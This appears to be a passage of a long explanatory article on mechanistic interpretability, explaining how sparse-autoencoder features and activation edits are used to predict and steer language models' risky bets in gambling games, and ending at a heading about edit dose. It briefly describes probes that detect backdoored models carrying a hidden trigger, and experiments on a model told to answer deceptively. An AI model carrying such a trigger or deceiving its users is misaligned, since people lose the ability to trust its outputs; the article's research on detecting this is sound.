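# Steering Language Models Between Risky and Safe Choices with Sparse-Autoencoder Features

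## Sparse autoencoders, features and ways to intervene

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without changing its prompt or trained weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate neural network that helps researchers choose what to edit. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features seem to stand for recognisable concepts, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or an even split of money. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied the method to economic choices, including choices between risky and safe options. They looked for features that are active when a model gambles or declines to, changed those features, and checked whether the model's choices changed as well. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the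 field that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts.

A feature can predict a model's next bet well without influencing it. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments lies in distinguishing prediction from influence, which requires exact terms for the choice, the model's internal state and the edit.

### Risk and bad judgement

Economists call an option risky when its possible outcomes spread widely around their average, and they usually measure that spread by the variance. Whether the option is a good deal depends on the average itself, the expected value. Someone who prefers a coin flip for $20 or nothing to a sure $10 accepts variance without giving up expected value, which is a matter of taste. Paying $10 for a certain $9 is a bad deal with no risk. A slot machine is both risky and a bad deal. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling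 Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on a slot machine that pays three times the stake with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. A $10 bet on it returns $9 on average, for an expected loss of $1, with a standard deviation of nearly $14.

A model that keeps playing such a machine may tolerate variance or may have the odds wrong, and an edit that makes it stop could have changed either its tolerance or its estimate of the odds. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second task. In each round, the model could leave with its money or take one of three gambles, ranked by variance. All three lose money on average, but the highest- and lowest-variance gambles have the same expected loss, so switching between those two changes the risk but not the expected return. The decision to leave is harder to interpret, because a strong enough preference for variance can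 justify taking a gamble that loses money on average.

### The model's state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, so at any depth the vector is the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers added. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, or the model's state, and usually write it as h. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It uses these probabilities to choose each token it writes, including those that state a $10 bet or a decision to stop.

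Early attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time ran into trouble because many neurons, the individual units inside each layer, responded to several apparently unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, and the slight interference between concepts does little harm as long as few are present at once. Any single neuron then contributes to the directions of many concepts. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT found overlaps of this kind in the output layers of four families of open models. All tokens had a representation, and the overlap between their vectors shrank in proportion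 as the models grew wider.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed how much neurons mix unrelated concepts. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his reading of a well-known neuron in an image model that is active for the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it is also active for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions can guarantee a complete picture of a neuron.

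The argument is about neurons inside the layers, but the SAEs in the risk studies work on the residual stream, where individual coordinates have little special significance. To a first approximation, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Even if the neurons turn out to be easy to interpret, some method is still needed to find meaningful directions in the stream.

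### How an SAE rewrites the state

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the state h and computes one number for each entry i in its dictionary, the activation zᵢ, which is zero or positive:

z = max(0, W h + c)

W and c are weights that the SAE learns in training. The decoder then rebuilds the state:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, m is the number of features, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a fixed vector in the same space as h. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the decoder for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released. Gemma Scope's encoder differs slightly from the formula above because it sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

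The SAE learns from a large number of the model's states by minimising the sum of the squared distance between h and ĥ and a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could use all its features for every state, and no single feature would need to mean anything. If the penalty is too heavy, ĥ becomes a poor copy of h. Neither term refers to concepts, but researchers hope that a dictionary that describes each state with few entries will end up with entries people can recognise.

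The copy is never perfect. Writing e for what is left over, the exact account of the state is

h = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + e

and e can be large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which leaves up to a third outside the dictionary. If part of what drives a bet lies in e, a search through the features will miss it.

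### Labels and public dictionaries

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active and looks for what they share. Because there are thousands of features, people usually delegate this work. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common routine, in which a language model receives the passages and proposes a single label for them.

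Promoted tokens offer a second clue. To find them, the researcher applies the model's final output step to the direction dᵢ alone, as if it were the whole state, and sees which tokens score highest. This technique is called the logit lens. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, one feature's promoted tokens include "cleaner", "linen" and "clean". It is active on 0.026% of tokens, or about one in 4,000. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted features from a money-sharing game this way, counting "zero" and "minimal" as signs of self-interest, and "split" and "equal" as signs of fairness.

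The texts that activate a feature most strongly show what switches it on. Its promoted tokens show what its direction would do if it reached the output unaltered, though the layers in between usually transform it. Neither tests how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. Automatic labels are also noisy, as Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) observed in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*.

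Few groups train their own SAEs for this work, because good public ones exist. Lee and colleagues used Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and Llama Scope, which the OpenMOSS group released for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope comes in several sizes. Hussein and colleagues mapped a version with 16,384 features, while Tan and colleagues worked with 131,072 per layer. Zhang and colleagues used OpenSAE, a toolkit from Tsinghua University with its own dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Their 2,048 candidate features made up 0.024% of the total, which implies more than eight million features across the 32 layers.

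Llama Scope and OpenSAE thus provide different dictionaries for the same model, and a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that different teams' maps of a single model have conflicted. Both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries for newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen Scope and a set for Gemma 4.

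### Clamping, patching, adding and removing

Feature steering became widely known through the Claude 3 Sonnet work of 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they held it at ten times its highest activation in their text sample, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for coding errors to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. Interesting effects usually required values outside the natural range. At around a hundred times the natural maximum, the model's text degenerated into repetition.

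The same team compared features with a simpler tool, the difference between the model's average states on a few contrasting examples. In seven cases where a feature had steered the model successfully, the simpler method did as well in two and failed in five. The team had picked these cases because the features worked, so the comparison favours the features. According to Astral Codex Ten, enthusiasm for SAEs declined over the following year as practical uses generally failed to beat simpler methods.

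*Clamping* is the edit from those experiments. It fixes the activation of feature i at a chosen value v and leaves every other term of the state alone, including the error e. The new state is

h′ = h + (v − zᵢ) dᵢ

How far the edit moves the state depends on how active the feature already was. Hussein and colleagues describe a simpler variant that replaces the state with the edited reconstruction and so discards the reconstruction error e. Any change in behaviour then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of losing e, so a fair baseline is a run on the unedited reconstruction.

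*Activation patching* takes the new value from another run of the same model. In the general version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, a researcher runs the model on one input that produces the behaviour and on another that does not, then copies an internal state from the first run into the second. With an SAE the copy can cover selected features only:

h′ = h + Σ (zᵢ* − zᵢ) dᵢ

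where zᵢ* is the activation in the other run and the sum covers the selected features. Zhang and colleagues took their values from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single word ("generous" or "selfish"), at the same layer and the same token. Each imported number is one that the model really produces in some context, which is an advantage over a clamp at ten times the maximum. The combination can still be unnatural, because a value from one context may not fit with the rest of the state in another.

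*Adding a direction* needs no second run at the moment of the edit:

h′ = h + a d

The number a is the dose, and a negative dose subtracts the direction. The vector d can be a single feature's direction or a weighted sum of several. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the difference in its activation between the generous and the selfish prompt, then summed the results. At a single layer and token, adding that sum to the selfish prompt's state with a dose of 1 would reproduce their patch exactly. Adding it to a neutral prompt's state pushes the model towards giving in general. The direction can also be computed without a dictionary. Lee and colleagues obtained a behaviour-built direction by subtracting the model's average state in rounds with low bets from its average state in rounds with high bets.

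*Removal* deletes whatever part of the state lies along a direction d of length one:

h′ = h − (h·d) d

The dot product h·d measures how far the state extends along d, and removal sets it to zero. Clamping a feature to zero is similar but removes less, because it subtracts only zᵢdᵢ, the feature's own contribution. Since the directions in a crowded dictionary overlap, other features and the error term also extend slightly along dᵢ, and removal deletes those parts too.

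Any sufficiently large edit will disturb a model somehow, so researchers usually repeat the edit with random directions of the same length. In 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.016 with any given direction, where 1 means identical, so a random edit of moderate size should have little effect on a specific mechanism. If it changes the betting as much as steering with the feature does, the experiment gives no evidence that the feature has a specific effect. Tan and colleagues compare feature steering with both a random edit and the unedited model, and count only the feature's gain over the stronger of the two. To check the effect of removing features, Liu and colleagues also remove random sets of the same size and average the results over ten sets.

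### Sufficient and necessary

If adding a direction makes a cautious model bet, the direction is sufficient to produce betting in that state and at that strength. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction when it bets without the intervention. To test that, a researcher has to remove the direction from a model that already bets. If the betting stops, the direction was necessary in that case. Most studies measure an average bet or a probability, so sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree.

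The two tests can disagree about the same network. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". When they spoiled one component at a time in a working run, they found that the behaviour needed three components: the encodings of the words, an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and a neuron in the following layer. When they repaired one component at a time in a spoiled run, only repairing the neuron restored the behaviour. The neuron comes last and combines what the other two supply, so repairing only one of those left part of its input missing.

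Redundancy produces the opposite mismatch. If two pathways can each trigger a bet, switching on either one is sufficient, but removing only one changes nothing because the other takes over. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a set of components "the mechanism" based on patching alone. A successful patch identifies one way to change the behaviour, and there may be others. Zhang and colleagues claim only that changing the features they patch is sufficient to alter how much the model gives away. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires four results before calling something a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

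Steering with a direction at ten times its natural strength may make the model bet through a mechanism it never uses in ordinary play. The result is useful for controlling the model, but it is weak evidence about why the model bets.

### A worked example

Take a model whose state has only two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), and suppose that its tendency to bet depends on the score

s = 0.8 h₁ − 0.6 h₂

The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score s into a probability, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At h = (1, 1) the score is 0.2 and the chance of betting is 0.55. The table gives the effect of four edits to that state.

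| Edit | New state | Score | Chance of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Add 2 × (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Remove (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Add 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.2, 2.6) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Remove (0.6, 0.8) | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The direction (1, 0) passes both tests. Adding it raises the chance of betting, and removing it lowers the chance, but only to 0.35, so betting depends partly on it. The direction (0.6, 0.8) fails both tests. A direction's effect depends on its dot product with the weights of the score, (0.8, −0.6). For (1, 0) the product is 0.8, so each unit of dose adds 0.8 to the score. For (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so no dose changes the score.

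Yet (0.6, 0.8) can predict betting very well. If h₂ stays at 1 over four rounds of play while h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the state's extent along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, and the chance of betting is 0.35, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.86. A researcher who fitted a readout, a formula that predicts behaviour from internal activity, could settle on this direction and find that it ranks every round correctly. The ranking works because only h₁ happens to vary in these rounds, and the direction has an overlap of 0.6 with (1, 0). But steering along the direction changes both h₁ and h₂, and their effects on the score cancel.

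A real model has thousands of dimensions, and its later layers do much more than compute one weighted sum, so exact cancellation would be rare. But partial cancellation is enough to make a direction that predicts a behaviour a poor way to control it. Lee and colleagues found this in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, where a readout from SAE features predicted risky betting but did not change the wager, while the direction built from behaviour did change it.

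## Reading risk from a model's features in betting games

That readout comes from the November 2026 version of the gambling study, which Lee and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The first version, from September 2025, had reported features that control betting. The rewritten paper uses features mainly to predict bets and tests control in separate experiments. The predictions are modestly accurate, and part of the apparent risk signal actually reflects how much money the model has left.

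### Three losing games

In all three of the study's games, a dollar wagered returns 90 cents on average. The player starts with $100 and may leave in any round. The slot machine pays three times the stake 30% of the time. In half of the slot machine games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model chose its own bet, from $5 to its whole balance. The prompt included the balance and the earlier rounds, and the researchers could add any combination of five lines to it. Two were instructions, one to set a target and one to maximise reward. The other three mentioned a possible hidden pattern, the triple payout and the 30% win rate. The researchers ran 50 games for each of the 32 combinations, so every model played 1,600 games per type of bet.

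The investment choice game offers four options in each round. In the version for open-weight models, the first pays nine times the stake with probability 0.1, the second 3.6 times with probability 0.25, and the third 1.8 times with probability 0.5. Each of these loses 10% of the stake on average, but the standard deviation of the payout per dollar staked falls from 2.70 to 1.56 to 0.90. The fourth option returns the stake and ends the game.

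In the mystery wheel game, the model is never told the odds. Out of 100 spins, the wheel lands on average 25 times on red, which pays double the wager, 8 times on blue, which pays triple, and twice on gold, which pays eight times the wager. The other 65 spins land on black, and the model loses its wager. The basic prompt ranks the zones only in words, describing gold as a rare jackpot. Only Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played this game, with wagers of up to $30.

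Lee and colleagues score each bet on three indicators. In round t, bₜ is the bet, Bₜ is the balance before the bet, and rₜ = bₜ/Bₜ is the bet ratio.

- Betting aggression is the ratio itself, rₜ.
- Extreme betting is 1 if rₜ ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- Loss chasing applies only after a lost round, and measures how far the ratio has risen since the losing bet. A yes-or-no version is 1 if rₜ > rₜ₋₁, and 0 otherwise.

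These scores depend on the balance as well as on how boldly the model bets. A player who bets $10 out of $100, loses, and bets $10 again has raised the ratio from 0.100 to 0.111. The yes-or-no version counts that as chasing a loss, although the stake hasn't changed. A feature that tracked only the balance would therefore predict risky betting to some extent.

### How the models played

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and even then none was its maker's strongest. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

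| Model | Slot machine, fixed bet | Slot machine, variable bet | Investment choice, no goal | Investment choice, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

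Every model went bankrupt more often on the slot machine when it chose its own bets. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because a player betting $10 a round needs at least ten losses to lose $100, while a player who can bet everything needs only one. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with variable bets came from a single large first wager. Lee and colleagues therefore compared fixed and variable betting with the same maximum bet in three of the commercial models. Variable betting produced more bankruptcies in 14 of 24 comparisons and fewer in 2. The other 8 were ties, all from two models that never went bankrupt under the plainest prompt.

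A further test on Llama-3.1-8B relaxed one betting restriction at a time. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the game set the stake at $70, in 5% when the model chose its stake once, up to $70, and in 85% when it could revise the stake every round. Raising the cap to $100 did not increase bankruptcies further (80%). The average bet fell from $67.80 under the imposed stake to $30.90 with free revision, but the model played longer. After its first loss, it bet again 18% of the time under the imposed stake and every time when it could revise, and the average game grew from 1 round to 16. A $70 loss leaves only $30, and the model usually stopped after one. Smaller bets kept it playing, and a long enough run of bets at a 10% expected loss will usually exhaust the balance.

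Bankruptcy in these games comes largely from continuing to play, but the three indicators measure bet size. The readouts for the slot machine and the mystery wheel exclude decisions to stop, so they cannot help explain why a model keeps playing.

Not knowing the odds explains little of the behaviour. Llama went bankrupt in 79.0% of variable-bet games whose prompts gave both the payout and the win rate, and in 70.1% of the others. But the prompts that gave both also tended to contain more of the optional lines, and bankruptcy rose with the number of lines, from 11.5% with none to 59.0% with all five across four models. Among prompts with the same number of lines, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt gave both the payout and the win rate. Stating the odds may therefore help a little, but most of the losing play remains. An explicit reminder that stopping maximises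 expected value reduced bankruptcies in variable-bet games much more.

Asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the average bankruptcy rate in the investment choice from about 19% to 36%. Nearly all of the rise came from the four commercial models. The effect on Gemma and Llama matters because they are the only models in the study whose internal states the researchers could inspect. Gemma's bankruptcy rate barely moved and Llama's rose by less than four points, although Gemma raised its target mid-game in 35% of games with goals and Llama did so in 20%. The goal instruction had a clearer effect on their slot-machine play, where it increased the bet ratio by about 0.05.

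### Building the readout

At each decision, Lee and colleagues recorded the model's state at layer 22 and ran it through a public SAE for that layer, with 131,072 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. They divided the games into five groups, or folds, then trained the readout on four folds and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold had been the test once. They kept all rounds of a game in the same fold because neighbouring rounds share most of their history. Training on round 6 of a game and testing on round 7 would overstate how well the readout predicts games it wasn't trained on.

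Within the four training folds the procedure has three steps.

1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to predict the indicator from the balance and the round number. The researchers subtract its prediction. The remainder, y, is the part of the betting that those two facts leave unexplained.
2. They rank the features by how closely the ordering of their activations matches the ordering of y, and keep the top 200.
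3. They fit a ridge regression to those 200 activations. This is a linear formula with a penalty on large weights:

ŷ = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀₀z₂₀₀

The weights minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + 100 Σwᵢ². Without the second term, which penalises large weights, features that are usually active together could get very large weights of opposite sign that fit the training games but predict poorly on new ones.

The score on the test fold is

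R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score means that the readout does worse than guessing the average.

### How much the features predict

| Model and game | Bets and choices | Loss chasing | Betting aggression | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 12,246 | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
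| Gemma, investment choice | 5,735 | 0.007 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 8,948 | 0.107 | 0.072 | −0.022 |
| Llama, slot machine | 45,551 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Llama, investment choice | 2,064 | 0.021 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| Llama, mystery wheel | 57,220 | 0.145 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

These scores are low. Gemma's R² of 0.167 for betting aggression on the slot machine means that predicted and actual values have a correlation of about 0.41, and that the typical error is about 9% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. Even for the best result, 0.307, the error is only 17% smaller. Four of the 18 results fail the paper's test, which requires R² to be more than twice its standard error. Lee and colleagues therefore call the readouts weak monitoring signals. Some of the shortfall is probably unavoidable, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and no reading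 of its state could predict that part of the bet.

The signal is weak, but most of it is real. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, describes the standard check, in which a researcher fits the readout to random labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Lee and colleagues shuffled their labels among rounds with similar balances and repeated the fit. For yes-or-no loss chasing on the slot machine, R² fell from 0.246 to −0.065 on Gemma and from 0.345 to −0.107 on Llama. They also tested the readout on prompt combinations left out of training. It performed above chance in all six pairings of model and game, with R² between 0.061 and 0.326, so it had learned more than how to recognise particular prompts.

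On the slot machine, Llama's features predict betting aggression almost as well at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model, as at layer 22, with an R² of 0.101 and 0.109 respectively. The prediction may therefore depend more on how the model has encoded the situation than on a decision it has reached. On Gemma, R² rises from 0.059 to 0.167 between those layers, so the prediction at layer 22 may depend more on something the model computes between them.

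The score also depends on the prompt. With the goal instruction, R² for betting aggression on the slot machine rose from 0.063 to 0.153 for Gemma and from 0.082 to 0.113 for Llama. The increase persisted when the researchers compared only rounds within the same range of balances. They interpret it as risk becoming easier to read. Some of the increase may simply come from bets varying more, because a readout can't explain much when bets hardly vary. R² is close to zero with fixed bets, and Gemma tends to bet little or stop without the goal instruction.

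### A leak in the balance correction

The first step of the procedure, which subtracts the part of the bet that a random forest predicts from balance and round number, can itself produce a misleadingly good result. A random forest partly memorises its training data. If it is trained on all the games, that data includes the bets from the test rounds, and the remainders used to train and test the readout contain traces of those bets.

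Lee and colleagues ran the procedure with the forest fitted to all the data, and again with it fitted only to the training folds. For yes-or-no loss chasing on the mystery wheel, Llama's R² was 0.779 the first way and 0.293 the second. A reader who saw only the first score might have concluded that a few hundred features almost determine whether the model chases a loss. Gemma's R² for the same game fell from 0.482 to 0.108. The leak barely changed Llama's score on the slot machine (0.325 against 0.323), and the scores for betting aggression were the same to three decimal places. All the scores in the table above come from the stricter procedure.

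The same rule applies in brain imaging, where researchers often correct for differences between scanning sites. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* recommends estimating that correction from the training data within each fold. It also warns against choosing predictive features from the whole dataset before splitting it. The gambling readout avoids that error too, since it picks its 200 features again for each set of training folds.

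Confining the correction to the training data doesn't always make it safe. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) removed a nuisance variable from the predictors, whereas the gambling study removes it from the target. As a deliberately extreme test, they used the outcome itself as the nuisance variable, in data on which bank customers would open a deposit. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. After the correction, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the predictors first, which should leave nothing to learn, it still reached 0.99. Tiny differences in the corrected numbers had preserved the information that the correction should have removed. Logistic regression, a linear method, couldn't exploit them. The gambling readout is linear and corrects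 only the target, so this fault is unlikely to affect it, but the example shows why a corrected result still needs a shuffled control.

### A different rule for each game

The 200 features don't seem to stand for risk in general. On Gemma, every feature readout that Lee and colleagues trained on one game and tested on another did worse than guessing the average. Features that went with risky play on the slot machine went with safe play on the mystery wheel.

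The readouts seem to fail to transfer between games for different reasons in the two models. On Gemma, the sets of 200 features that best predict betting aggression in each game overlap heavily. The slot machine and the mystery wheel share 135 features, and the other two pairs of games share 121 and 112. The readouts therefore use many of the same features but weight them differently. On Llama, each pair of games shares only 11 to 28 features. This is more than the one or so expected by chance, but each game's readout still uses largely its own features. The models have separate SAE dictionaries, so the difference could come from the SAEs as much as from the models. Dictionary size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma's dictionary is four times as large and would, if anything, offer more ways to pick different features for each game.

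The researchers then looked for a direction shared across games in the model's internal state itself, without using the sparse autoencoder's features. For each game, they subtracted the average state in rounds where the model chose to stop from the average state in rounds that ended in bankruptcy. They extracted a shared direction from two games and measured how well it separated bankruptcies from voluntary stops in the third. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.80 for the slot machine, 0.74 for the investment choice and 0.52 for the mystery wheel. Adding a second shared direction raised the AUC to 0.91 for the mystery wheel and 0.84 for the slot machine, but lowered it to 0.60 for the investment choice.

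An AUC of 0.80 is less impressive given that random directions on Gemma reach 0.61 to 0.69. They score this high because the two endings differ so much that an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference. The most obvious difference is the balance, which is empty or nearly empty after a bankruptcy, whatever the model's attitude to risk, but usually not when the model chose to leave. When the researchers removed everything in the state that varies linearly with the balance, Gemma's single shared direction fell to between 0.54 and 0.55, below the random directions in all three games. Llama's stayed above them, at 0.66 against 0.59 for the slot machine and 0.67 against 0.57 for the mystery wheel, but the margin for the investment choice was only 0.006. Gemma's shared direction therefore mostly reflects the balance, while Llama may have a weak signal of something else that is common to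 the games.

Even that signal is ambiguous. A model may stop because it is cautious or because it has won enough on risky bets to reach its target, and comparing how games end does not distinguish the two cases.

### What the state adds to the game log

An internal readout is useful as a monitor only if it improves on the game log, which already shows the balance, the round and the earlier results. For Gemma on the slot machine, Lee and colleagues predicted betting aggression from the log alone (R² 0.140), from the SAE features alone (0.167) and from both (0.205). Adding the features to the log raised R² by about 0.065. The gain was 0.045 when the cross-validation folds kept rounds in the same game state together.

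The features have less of an advantage over a longer log. The model's raw state still added 0.059 over 65 variables from the game's record, however the folds were formed. The 200 SAE features added 0.044 when the folds kept whole games together, but only 0.0024 when they kept game states together, well short of the 0.017 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile gain. The features therefore carry the state's extra information less reliably than the state itself does.

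A model's state before it writes anything is a fixed function of the prompt, and *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the general point that hidden states cannot contain knowledge absent from the complete input. If the state predicts better than the log, either the log omits something in the prompt, such as its wording or the exact order of wins and losses, or the model has combined the facts into a form that a linear formula can use. To isolate the second, more interesting possibility, a researcher would have to compare the readout with a strong predictor that works from the full prompt.

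Such a monitor also has limited practical use in these games, because the model's bet is visible a moment later. An early warning with an R² of 0.2 would be more useful when the risky act is hard to observe or takes effect before anyone can check it. The review of interpretability research describes a success of that kind. In models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, a simple linear probe (another word for a readout) separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99, without requiring an explanation of why the models misbehave.

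### Why a good readout cannot identify a cause

Even a far better readout, with an R² of 0.9, would not show whether any of its features influences the bet. The prompt affects both the features and the bet, so they can be correlated without either affecting the other. For example, the slot-machine prompt sometimes includes a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses". If losing streaks change how the model plays, a feature that is active on that line would help predict the bet, even if later layers get the streak from somewhere else in the state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. It recommends treating a probe as a source of hypotheses and testing them by intervention.

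The weights in the formula don't identify the influential features either. When several features rise and fall together, the penalty determines how the regression divides the weight among them, and the division can be arbitrary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using Gemma-2-9B's states, and they varied the strength of the penalty. The probe's accuracy on the training data never fell below 98%, but the 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely. Of all the features in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest one, only 7% were in both lists.

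For their main experiment, the researchers chose a probe without that problem and tested whether its features affect the model's answers. The model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked 16,384 Gemma Scope features at layer 20 by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how much a small change in the feature shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 54 features that appeared in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing 54 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

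The amount removed from the state doesn't explain the difference. The 16 features most aligned with the probe accounted for 13.9% of the state's length, against 5.7% for 16 features in both rankings, yet removing the probe-aligned set flipped about half as many answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so in this case the readout did lie along something the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on activation as well as alignment, removing them flipped 17.6%. A readout can therefore be a good place to start looking for causes. The experiment covers one layer and one task, though it uses the same model as the gambling study and a dictionary from the same family.

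Even before SAEs, researchers had found that a property can be easy to detect in a model's internal states even if the model makes little use of it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted properties such as a word's part of speech from the internal states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. The size of this effect did not correlate with how well a probe could detect the property.

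Financial judgements are closer to betting. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted one paragraph about a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, into company filings and asked models for an investment judgement. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect faded as they lengthened the filing with unrelated text, and became indistinguishable from noise between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model could still retrieve the risk correctly for all twelve companies, and its internal states at the paragraph's position still encoded it. A readout at that position would therefore not have shown whether the risk affected the decision.

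A poor readout also doesn't show that the features have no effect on the model's choices. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, found that swapping certain parts of the middle layers between images changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the corresponding parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. The near-zero scores for extreme betting on Gemma's mystery wheel may mean only that the model almost never bets half its balance in that game, so the readout has hardly any examples to learn from.

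## Adding and removing directions during betting

Lee and colleagues tested whether a direction influences the bet by adding it to or removing it from the states of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models were choosing how much to bet. They tested three directions: one from the SAE readout, one that tracks the balance, and one built from the model's own bets. Only the direction built from bets passed their test for changing the bet.

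### How the researchers built the directions

The behaviour-built direction compares rounds of bold and cautious betting. To judge boldness, the researchers used a random forest to predict the bet ratio from the balance and the round number, as in the readout procedure, and ranked rounds by how far the actual ratio exceeded the prediction. At each layer they then computed

d = (average state in the top quarter of rounds) − (average state in the bottom quarter)

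and scaled d to length one. They used only variable-bet rounds without the goal instruction, and kept the 500 games that supplied the test cases out of the calculation.

The readout direction is the sum of the SAE directions of the readout's 200 features, each multiplied by its weight in the regression:

r = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₀₀d₂₀₀

again scaled to length one. For Gemma, the researchers computed r at layer 22 and copied it to every layer they edited. For Llama, they fitted a new readout at each edited layer, using that layer's own dictionary.

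The balance direction is the single direction that best summarises how the state was measured to change with the balance and with the round number. A positive dose corresponds to a higher balance. This direction helps to check whether an edit changes the bet only by changing what the state encodes about the money left.

### The edit and its dose

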